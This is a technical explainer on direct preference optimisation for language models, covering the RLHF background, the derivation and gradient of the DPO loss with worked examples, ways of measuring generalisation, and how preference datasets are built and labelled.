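# Direct preference optimisation: how it works and what it does for generalisation in language models

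## Background: learning from preferences, and what generalisation means

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI credited for the first ChatGPT. Developers took DPO up widely from late 2023, largely because it is easy to run and needs less compute than RLHF. Some researchers also credit it with better generalisation, meaning better performance on material unlike the training data. Judging that claim requires knowing what DPO replaces and which of several meanings of "generalisation" is intended.

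### Answer probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ. The symbol π stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.18. Long answers have tiny probabilities (about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ for two hundred tokens at 0.8 each), so software adds logarithms instead of multiplying. The absolute probability rarely matters, because preference methods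 mostly use the ratio between an answer's probability now and its probability before training.

A model that has only been pretrained on web text continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which such a model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. It raises the log-probability of each answer token given all the tokens before it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt tokens.

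SFT is limited because each example shows one acceptable answer, but not which answers to avoid or what makes this one better than an answer that is almost acceptable. Preference training provides this contrast by comparing whole answers, whereas SFT works token by token.

### RLHF in three stages

RLHF begins with SFT and adds two more stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. For SFT, they used about 13,000 prompts with answers that hired labellers had written.

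Next, the labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs of answers. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number as the score of an answer. Researchers call such a network an explicit reward model to distinguish it from the implicit one inside a DPO model.

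The labels give only an order, so something has to connect scores with choices. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. This is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point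 lower.

The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The coefficient beta (β) controls the strength of the penalty, which is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here the KL divergence is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers sampled from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

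Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares the reward for each answer with a prediction from an additional network, the value function. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if the reward was above the prediction and less likely if it was below, but stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved a set fraction from its starting value. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, has no value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so GRPO makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and gets no reward signal from the other two.

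Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF worked well enough for labellers to prefer answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Why practitioners wanted something simpler

However, this training requires several models at once. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter by Lambert in the same book, lists the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference model and, with PPO, the value function, which is another large language model that changes during training. The policy also has to generate new answers throughout training, which takes a lot of computation.

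The process can also be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of this to noisy gradients, which vary a great deal from batch to batch without a good baseline to subtract from the reward. The value function that should provide this baseline is itself hard to train. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion. The reward is also only a proxy for what people want. Lambert describes RLHF as prone to over-optimisation, in which training raises the score at the expense of the quality that the score was meant to measure.

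DPO keeps the preference pairs and the reference model but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step. It trains the policy directly with a classification loss, much like the one used to train a reward model, and doesn't sample from the policy during training.

### What researchers test when they test generalisation

Generalisation ordinarily means performance on data outside the training set. In work on DPO, that covers tests of quite different abilities.

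One kind of test measures how well a model ranks answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, take answer pairs from outside the training data and count how often a model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Guessing would get 50%. Ouyang and colleagues ran this kind of test on their reward models by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out labellers and 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. For comparison, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

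Other tests have the model answer new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, which researchers call in-distribution prompts. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, took their test prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. A judge, either a person or another language model, compares each answer with a reference answer, and the share of comparisons the model wins is its win rate. A model that ranks answers well may not write good ones. A ranking test supplies both answers, and the model may order them correctly even if none of its own samples is as good as the better one.

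The most demanding tests require the model to write good answers in a new domain, format or language. Such material is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data in some stated way. InstructGPT's training data was more than 96% English, yet the model answered questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though Ouyang and colleagues examined this only informally. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. In *Metis-SPECS* (2025), all the tasks involved reasoning, and only the required response format changed. These shifts differ greatly in size, so success with a new answer format is weak evidence that a model will succeed in a new language.

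### Prompt shift, response shift and preference shift

It helps to be exact about which part of the data has changed. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the distribution behind a preference dataset as a product of three factors:

P(prompt) × P(answer pair | prompt) × P(label | prompt, answer pair)

Prompt shift is a change in the first factor. Lin and colleagues create this shift by training on comparisons of Reddit post summaries and testing on comparisons of CNN and Daily Mail article summaries.

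In response shift, the prompts stay the same but the answers come from a different source. Lin and colleagues keep the prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset but replace the answers with ones from versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Response shift also arises during training, because as the policy changes, it writes answers that differ from those in the original pairs.

Preference shift is a change in the labels, where people now choose differently between the same two answers to the same prompt. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of users' preferences drifting over time, and reports that standard DPO does worse when the reward used in evaluation differs from the one used in training. This is unsurprising, because even a model that has learned the old preferences perfectly will be wrong about the new ones, and it cannot learn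 from the old pairs how preferences have changed.

Jian and Yang hold the answer-pair factor fixed because the answers in a stored dataset are already written. They add a group-level shift, in which the mix of user populations changes between training and deployment.

Real changes of domain tend to combine several of these shifts. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on questions from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. With an ordinary judge, the DPO model won 61.45% of comparisons on the cooking questions, but it often answered like an engineer, for example by discussing roast turkey in terms of heat and fat. With a judge instructed to penalise answers in the wrong community's style, its win rate fell to 57.62%, and the win rate of a model trained with SFT alone fell by about three points. The ordinary judge's scores therefore reflected the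 prompt shift but not most of the preference shift.

### The generalisation gap and the target score

Once the shift is fixed, there are still two ways to keep score. The simplest is performance on the target domain, the new one. The alternative is the generalisation gap, which is performance on the source domain (where the training data came from) minus performance on the target. The two measures can point in opposite directions, as three invented models show:

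| Model | Source win rate | Target win rate | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| B | 85% | 60% | 25 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Model B has the largest gap and also performs best on the target domain. Model C has no gap because it performs equally badly on both domains.

The contrast between A and B occurs in practice. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries. After SFT alone, its win rate was 59.57% on Reddit posts and 36.07% on news articles, a gap of 23.50 points. After SFT followed by DPO, the win rates were 89.87% and 58.09%, a gap of 31.78 points. DPO made generalisation worse as measured by the gap but better as measured by the target score, because it added about 30 points on Reddit posts and 22 on news articles. Karouzos and colleagues fairly call this over-specialisation to the source domain, but anyone who needed news summaries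 would still choose the DPO model over the SFT one.

The gap also reflects any difference in difficulty between the two domains. The same Llama model had a gap of 29.01 points before any fine-tuning, so a gap of 30 points is not by itself evidence that a training method generalises badly. A large gap is still a sign that results from the source domain will overstate performance elsewhere.

### Two baselines

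A claim that DPO generalises better also needs a baseline, and researchers use two.

Comparisons of DPO with SFT should show whether the rejected answers add anything that transfers. The cleanest design gives both methods the same material. *Metis-SPECS* does this by training DPO on preference pairs and SFT on the chosen answers from those pairs, with equal data budgets. More commonly, DPO starts from an SFT model, as in the Reddit experiment above, so the DPO model has had more training as well as a different kind. There is some reason to expect DPO to generalise better than SFT, because Lambert writes that RLHF generalises far better across domains than SFT does, and DPO aims at the same objective as RLHF. But DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and RLHF's advantage may depend on the fresh answers it generates during training.

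Comparing DPO with reinforcement learning is a way to find out what DPO loses, if anything, by training without an explicit reward model or fresh samples from the policy. Both methods can start from the same preferences, but reinforcement learning can also train on prompts that nobody has labelled, because the reward model can score whatever the policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues listed how the two methods compare on out-of-distribution data among the open questions in the paper that introduced DPO.

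## How direct preference optimisation works

DPO starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises in its last stage, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged a known formula for the policy that maximises this quantity, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy. They then put that expression into the loss that normally trains a reward model, so minimising the loss trains the policy directly.

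### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, and the average runs over answers sampled from π. Reinforcement learning approaches the maximum by trial and error, but the problem also has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives in small steps. Dividing by β and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

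average of [ log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

average of log [ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one yet, because its values for all the possible answers don't add up to 1. Their sum is

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β), summed over every answer y

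and dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The sum Z(x), called the partition function, does not depend on π, so only the KL divergence affects which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

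In other words, the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward / β) and then rescales. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward". Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
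| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.04 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.733, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.74 and a KL divergence of 0.19, so it scores 0.55 on the RLHF objective. The reference policy, with an average reward of 0.30 and no divergence, scores 0.30. A policy that always gave answer A would get the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.31.

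A smaller β moves the optimum further from the starting probabilities. With β = 10, the three probabilities would be 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18, close to where they started, and with β = 0.1, answer A would have a probability above 99.99%.

This formula predates DPO, but nobody can evaluate it directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of exactly 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

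### Solving for the reward

Their way round the problem was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy is optimal:

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The example confirms this. The probability of answer A rose from 0.5 to 0.784, and the logarithm of the ratio 0.784/0.5 is 0.45. Adding log Z, which is 0.55, recovers the reward of 1. For B the sum is −0.55 + 0.55 = 0, and for C it is −1.55 + 0.55 = −1.

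The expression still contains Z(x). But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels. Writing y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one,

r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = β log (π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log (π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))

For A and B the difference is 0.45 − (−0.55) = 1, so people should prefer A to B 73% of the time. Everything on the right-hand side is now easy to compute, since we can get the probability of any answer from a language model. Z(x) cancels only when both answers have the same prompt, which is why a preference pair has a single prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of three or more answers. Lambert reports that practitioners use this version far less.

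### The loss

A reward model's loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO substitutes the expression above for the reward difference. It also replaces π*, which nobody has, with π_θ, the policy in training (θ stands for its adjustable weights):

loss = −log σ( β log (π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log (π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

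Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs.

The two terms inside the brackets are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. An answer's implicit reward is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less probable. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

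RLHF fixes a reward and looks for the best policy. DPO can replace π* with π_θ because any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, and training looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels. This explains the original paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Sharma (2026), in *The Post-Training Frontier*, a Stanford lecture by one of the inventors of DPO, describes the method as binary classification. The classifier predicts which of two answers people preferred, and its only trainable parameters are the language model's weights.

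### One pair, worked through

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, partway through training, the models give these log-probabilities to the two answers in a pair:

| Answer | Policy | Reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −45 | −44 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.574 that people prefer the chosen answer, and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554.

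At the start of training, the policy is usually identical to the reference model. Both implicit rewards are then 0, so for every pair the margin is 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Training has reduced the loss on this pair by only 0.14, even though the chosen answer is now about seven times as probable as before (e² ≈ 7.4). With β at 0.1, large changes in probability produce only a modest margin.

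The reference model already gave the chosen answer a higher log-probability than the rejected one, −42 against −44, but this lead adds nothing to the margin. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, a method from about the same time as DPO whose loss has no reference model. Its ranking term falls to zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed amount. If that amount were 1, the term would be zero for this pair before training began. DPO would still push the two answers apart, because its loss depends only on how their log-probabilities change relative to the reference model.

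The loss also depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards. The margin would still be 0.3 if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 4, so DPO can lower the loss while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

### The gradient

The gradient of the loss shows how one pair changes the model. If u is the margin, the slope of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities change with θ, and the chain rule gives

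gradient = −β × σ(implicit reward of y_r − implicit reward of y_c) × [ ∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x) ]

The optimiser moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. The square brackets therefore contain two pushes, one that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and one that lowers that of the rejected answer. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies both. It is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer being the preferred one:

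| Margin | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight on the example pair has dropped to 0.426, and with a margin of 3 it would be 0.047. A pair that the model ranks badly wrong gets a weight close to 1. The weight depends on the model's error, not on how strongly the labeller preferred one answer, because the label records only which answer they chose.

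Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters. They tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weighting. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when" repeated dozens of times. Because the method produced meaningless output on summarisation and dialogue, they left it out of those comparisons and used it only in a simpler experiment on the sentiment of film reviews.

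*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* attributes the degeneration seen without the weight to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. An answer's log-probability can fall without limit, so an unweighted loss can always improve by making a rejected answer still less likely, long after the model has stopped producing it. Those updates also alter parameters that the model uses for ordinary text. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, which makes the updates smaller. The weight is also the only part of the gradient that contains the reference model, so removing it removes everything that ties the policy to its starting point. The published evidence for degeneration is a pair of sample outputs, not a measured comparison, but the explanation fits the mathematics.

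### What a training step computes

The original code for the loss is only a few lines long, and standard libraries still follow it closely. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives a miniature example of a pair: the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". For each batch of such pairs, the software does the following:

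1. It attaches both answers to the prompt and converts the text into tokens.
2. It runs the policy on both sequences and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens, leaving out the prompt. This gives one number for each answer.
3. It obtains the same two numbers from the reference model.
4. It subtracts the rejected answer's log-probability from the chosen answer's, once for the policy and once for the reference model. For the pair worked through above, the results are 5 and 2.
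5. It takes the difference between these results, multiplies it by β to get the margin (0.1 × 3 = 0.3), and computes the loss.
6. It averages the loss over the batch, calculates the gradient and updates the policy's weights. The reference model stays as it was.

DPO trains on existing answers, so the model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer in parallel, whereas PPO has to generate its training answers one token at a time.

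The probabilities that the reference model assigns to the responses in the dataset never change, so developers can calculate them once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use, because only one model needs to be loaded during training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical tutorial, lists this saving as a clear advantage of DPO over RLHF.

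Software also records the average implicit rewards, the average margin and the "accuracy", which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The example pair would count as accurate. Like other ranking scores, accuracy does not measure how well the model writes.

### Beta, the reference model and the SFT stage

The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty. Liu and colleagues describe the KL constraint as implicit, entering through the reference model in the log-ratios. Its strength depends on β, which converts changes in log-probability into reward.

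Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, a reward difference of 1. Over many such labels, the average loss is lowest when the margin is also 1. If β is 0.1, the log-probability of A has to gain 10 on that of B, so the odds of A against B rise by a factor of about 22,000. If β is 0.5, a gain of 2 is enough, and the odds rise by a factor of about seven. A higher β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. (If the labels were unanimous, the loss would go on falling as the margin grew, and no finite change would be enough.)

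Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in most experiments and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. Hugging Face's default is also 0.1. Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service, recommends starting with 0.1 in its guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*.

Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as static, because the dataset and β together determine the solution towards which training moves. Reinforcement learning instead penalises the policy on fresh samples throughout training, and some systems adjust the strength of the penalty as they go. A DPO run may stop well short of its solution, so the learning rate and the number of passes through the data also affect how far the policy moves. Learning rates for DPO are unusually low: Rafailov and colleagues used one millionth, which is also Hugging Face's default for DPO and a fiftieth of the default for its general-purpose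 trainer. According to Lambert, developers did not find settings and data that worked until about the autumn of 2023, several months after the paper appeared.

The reference model is normally the SFT model, which is also the policy's starting point. SFT matters because the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward. With β at 1, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward about 13 points higher than an answer with a reference probability of 0.5 to become equally likely. Good SFT makes reasonable answers probable, and DPO then shifts probability among them.

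In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model generates both answers in every pair, and people then label them. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from a different model. If the SFT model that generated the answers is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference. If it isn't, they first fine-tune their own model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the model that produced the data. They did this for their dialogue experiments, where the answers came from an unknown language model. Thinking Machines similarly advises that the starting model should already produce answers like those in the preference data. If it doesn't, they recommend running a light SFT stage or collecting new pairs from the model itself.

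### The equivalence theorem

By writing the reward as a log-ratio of two policies, DPO seems to restrict the rewards it can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it rules out nothing that matters. They call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f

Adding ten points to the reward for every answer to one prompt and subtracting three from the reward for every answer to another produces an equivalent reward function. The theory consists of four results.

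Equivalent reward functions, which differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt, give the same preference probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so f(x) cancels.

Equivalent reward functions also have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies Z(x) and every term π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) by the same factor, exp(f(x) / β), so the probabilities do not change. In the three-answer example, rewards of 11, 10 and 9 would give the same policy as rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

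The main theorem is that, if β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, every class of equivalent reward functions contains one of the form

r(x, y) = β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

for some policy π. The proof takes any reward function in the class and subtracts β log Z(x). This depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and the formula for the reward shows that what remains is the log-ratio of the optimal policy. In the example, subtracting 0.55 from the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 leaves 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy. The condition on the reference model is mild, because the final layer of a language model gives every token some probability, however small.

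Finally, each class has only one member of this form. If two policies had implicit rewards that differed by f(x), one policy's probabilities would equal the other's times exp(f(x) / β). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and the policies must be the same.

Equivalent reward functions fit the preference labels equally well and lead to the same optimal policy, so DPO loses no generality by learning the one that can be written as a log-ratio. An explicit reward model has no such rule for choosing among them, so its scores have no natural zero.

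### What "the same optimum as RLHF" assumes

The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that DPO will find it. DPO reaches the policy that maximises the RLHF objective under people's true preferences only if four further conditions hold. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally states versions of these conditions for a modified form of DPO.

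The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that DPO inherits from the reward model of standard RLHF.

The policy must be expressive enough. The theorem allows π to be any probability distribution over answers, but a real network can represent only some of them. Yang and colleagues require that, on every pair, the best policy the network can represent has a log-probability ratio within a stated error of the target.

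There must also be enough data. Yang and colleagues treat the preference pairs as independent samples from the true preferences. Under this assumption, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. The pairs must also cover the relevant answers. If those in the three-answer example compared only A with B, the loss would determine the ratio of A's probability to B's, but not the probability of C.

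Lastly, training has to end close to the lowest loss the policy can achieve. Yang and colleagues measure closeness as the average squared difference, across the pairs, between the trained policy's log-probability ratios and the best policy's. Whether a given run gets close enough is an empirical question; Hugging Face's default is to stop after three passes through the data.

Yang and colleagues add that the optimal policy must give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which may not happen if the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. Z(x) cancels whether or not this condition holds, because the cancellation concerns how the two probabilities change relative to the reference model, not their final order.

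*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) states that the policy RLHF would produce from a fitted reward model is one solution to the DPO objective. There may be others, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* gives a small example in which a whole family of policies minimises the DPO loss. Even the formal result is therefore narrower than the common summary that DPO and RLHF have the same solution.

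## The preference pairs it learns from

The results of DPO depend on where the answers in its preference pairs came from, and on who or what chose between them.

### What one pair contains

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. One has the prompt "How many chloroplasts do hyenas have?" The chosen answer begins "Hyenas are animals, and animals do not have chloroplasts", then explains what chloroplasts do and how animals get their food. The rejected answer puts the number at around 100. A language model had scored the answers 10 and 2.

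DPO uses neither score. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers often reduce rankings to one chosen and one rejected answer because such data is easy to optimise. This discards the size of the difference between the answers. Another UltraFeedback prompt asks for a creative substitute for one word in a sentence. Both answers suggest "INFUSE", and the only difference is that one uses "into" and the other "to". Both scored 8, so the choice between them is arbitrary, yet at the start of training this pair has as much weight as the one about hyenas.

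A pair also doesn't include the reason for the choice. The chosen answer about hyenas may have been preferred because it is true, because it corrects the question's premise, or because it is twice as long as the other answer (40 words against 20). The model can learn to separate truth from length only by training on many pairs, and only if true answers aren't usually longer. The label only ranks the two answers against each other, so the chosen one may still be bad.

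### How developers make pairs

The original way to get preference pairs is to ask people to choose between answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built its Helpful and Harmless dataset from conversations between crowdworkers and language models. At each turn the worker saw two possible answers. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest one. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so the other answer counts as the preferred one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Rafailov and colleagues, who used the dataset for their dialogue experiments, report that it contains 170,000 dialogues. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million human comparisons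 for its own models.

Preference labels depend on the instructions given to annotators as much as on the annotators themselves. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Annotators judging harmlessness may prefer a refusal that those judging helpfulness would mark as the worse answer.

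*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with GPT-4. Its 63,967 prompts came from six public datasets, and four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons. It also gave each answer an overall rating, presumably the source of the 10 and the 2 above. This produced 340,025 comparisons, nearly three times the 118,263 in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset.

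Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. The OpenR1-Math dataset contains 220,000 maths problems, each with two to four solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A program checked most of the solutions, and a language model judged the rest. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 16,500 problems that had at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and used the correct one as the chosen answer.

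The cheapest method skips judging the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two models of different sizes from the same family answer each prompt, and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. For comparison, they estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for one public dataset with 271,000 prompts cost about $10,000.

### How often the labels are wrong

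People often disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons. If every pair were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, a single label would match the majority view about 84% of the time. But the disagreements probably cluster in close pairs like the two "INFUSE" sentences.

AI labels don't remove the problem. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, and it predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%.

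Labelling the larger model's answer as the preferred one agreed with GPT-4o's choices on 80.5% of the pairs Geng and colleagues checked. This measures agreement with another model, not with people or with the truth. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with known correct answers. In the 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs where exactly one answer was correct, it was the larger model's in 84.5% to 89.1% of search tasks and 66.3% to 66.8% of reasoning tasks. In most pairs both answers were wrong, and nobody knows how often the larger model's was the less bad one.

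### The case for better chosen answers

Researchers disagree about what makes a pair useful. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They used a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt into tiers from best to worst, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from different combinations of tiers. The table gives results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The score is the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, with a judge model comparing the answers. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

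| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9 points when the chosen answer was always the best one, while changing the chosen answer moved it by 10.7 points when the rejected answer was always the worst one.

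The second comparison confounds two effects, because improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap within the pair. Pan and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that varied the two separately. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap nearly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the chosen answers and widened the gap by using worse rejected answers, the win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

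### The case for the difference within the pair

Geng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by training on pairs in which the chosen answer is no better than what the model would write itself, as long as the rejected answer is worse.

The first test of this used bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two increased it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the labels cut the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference between paired answers and went well past the number of headings in the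 chosen ones.

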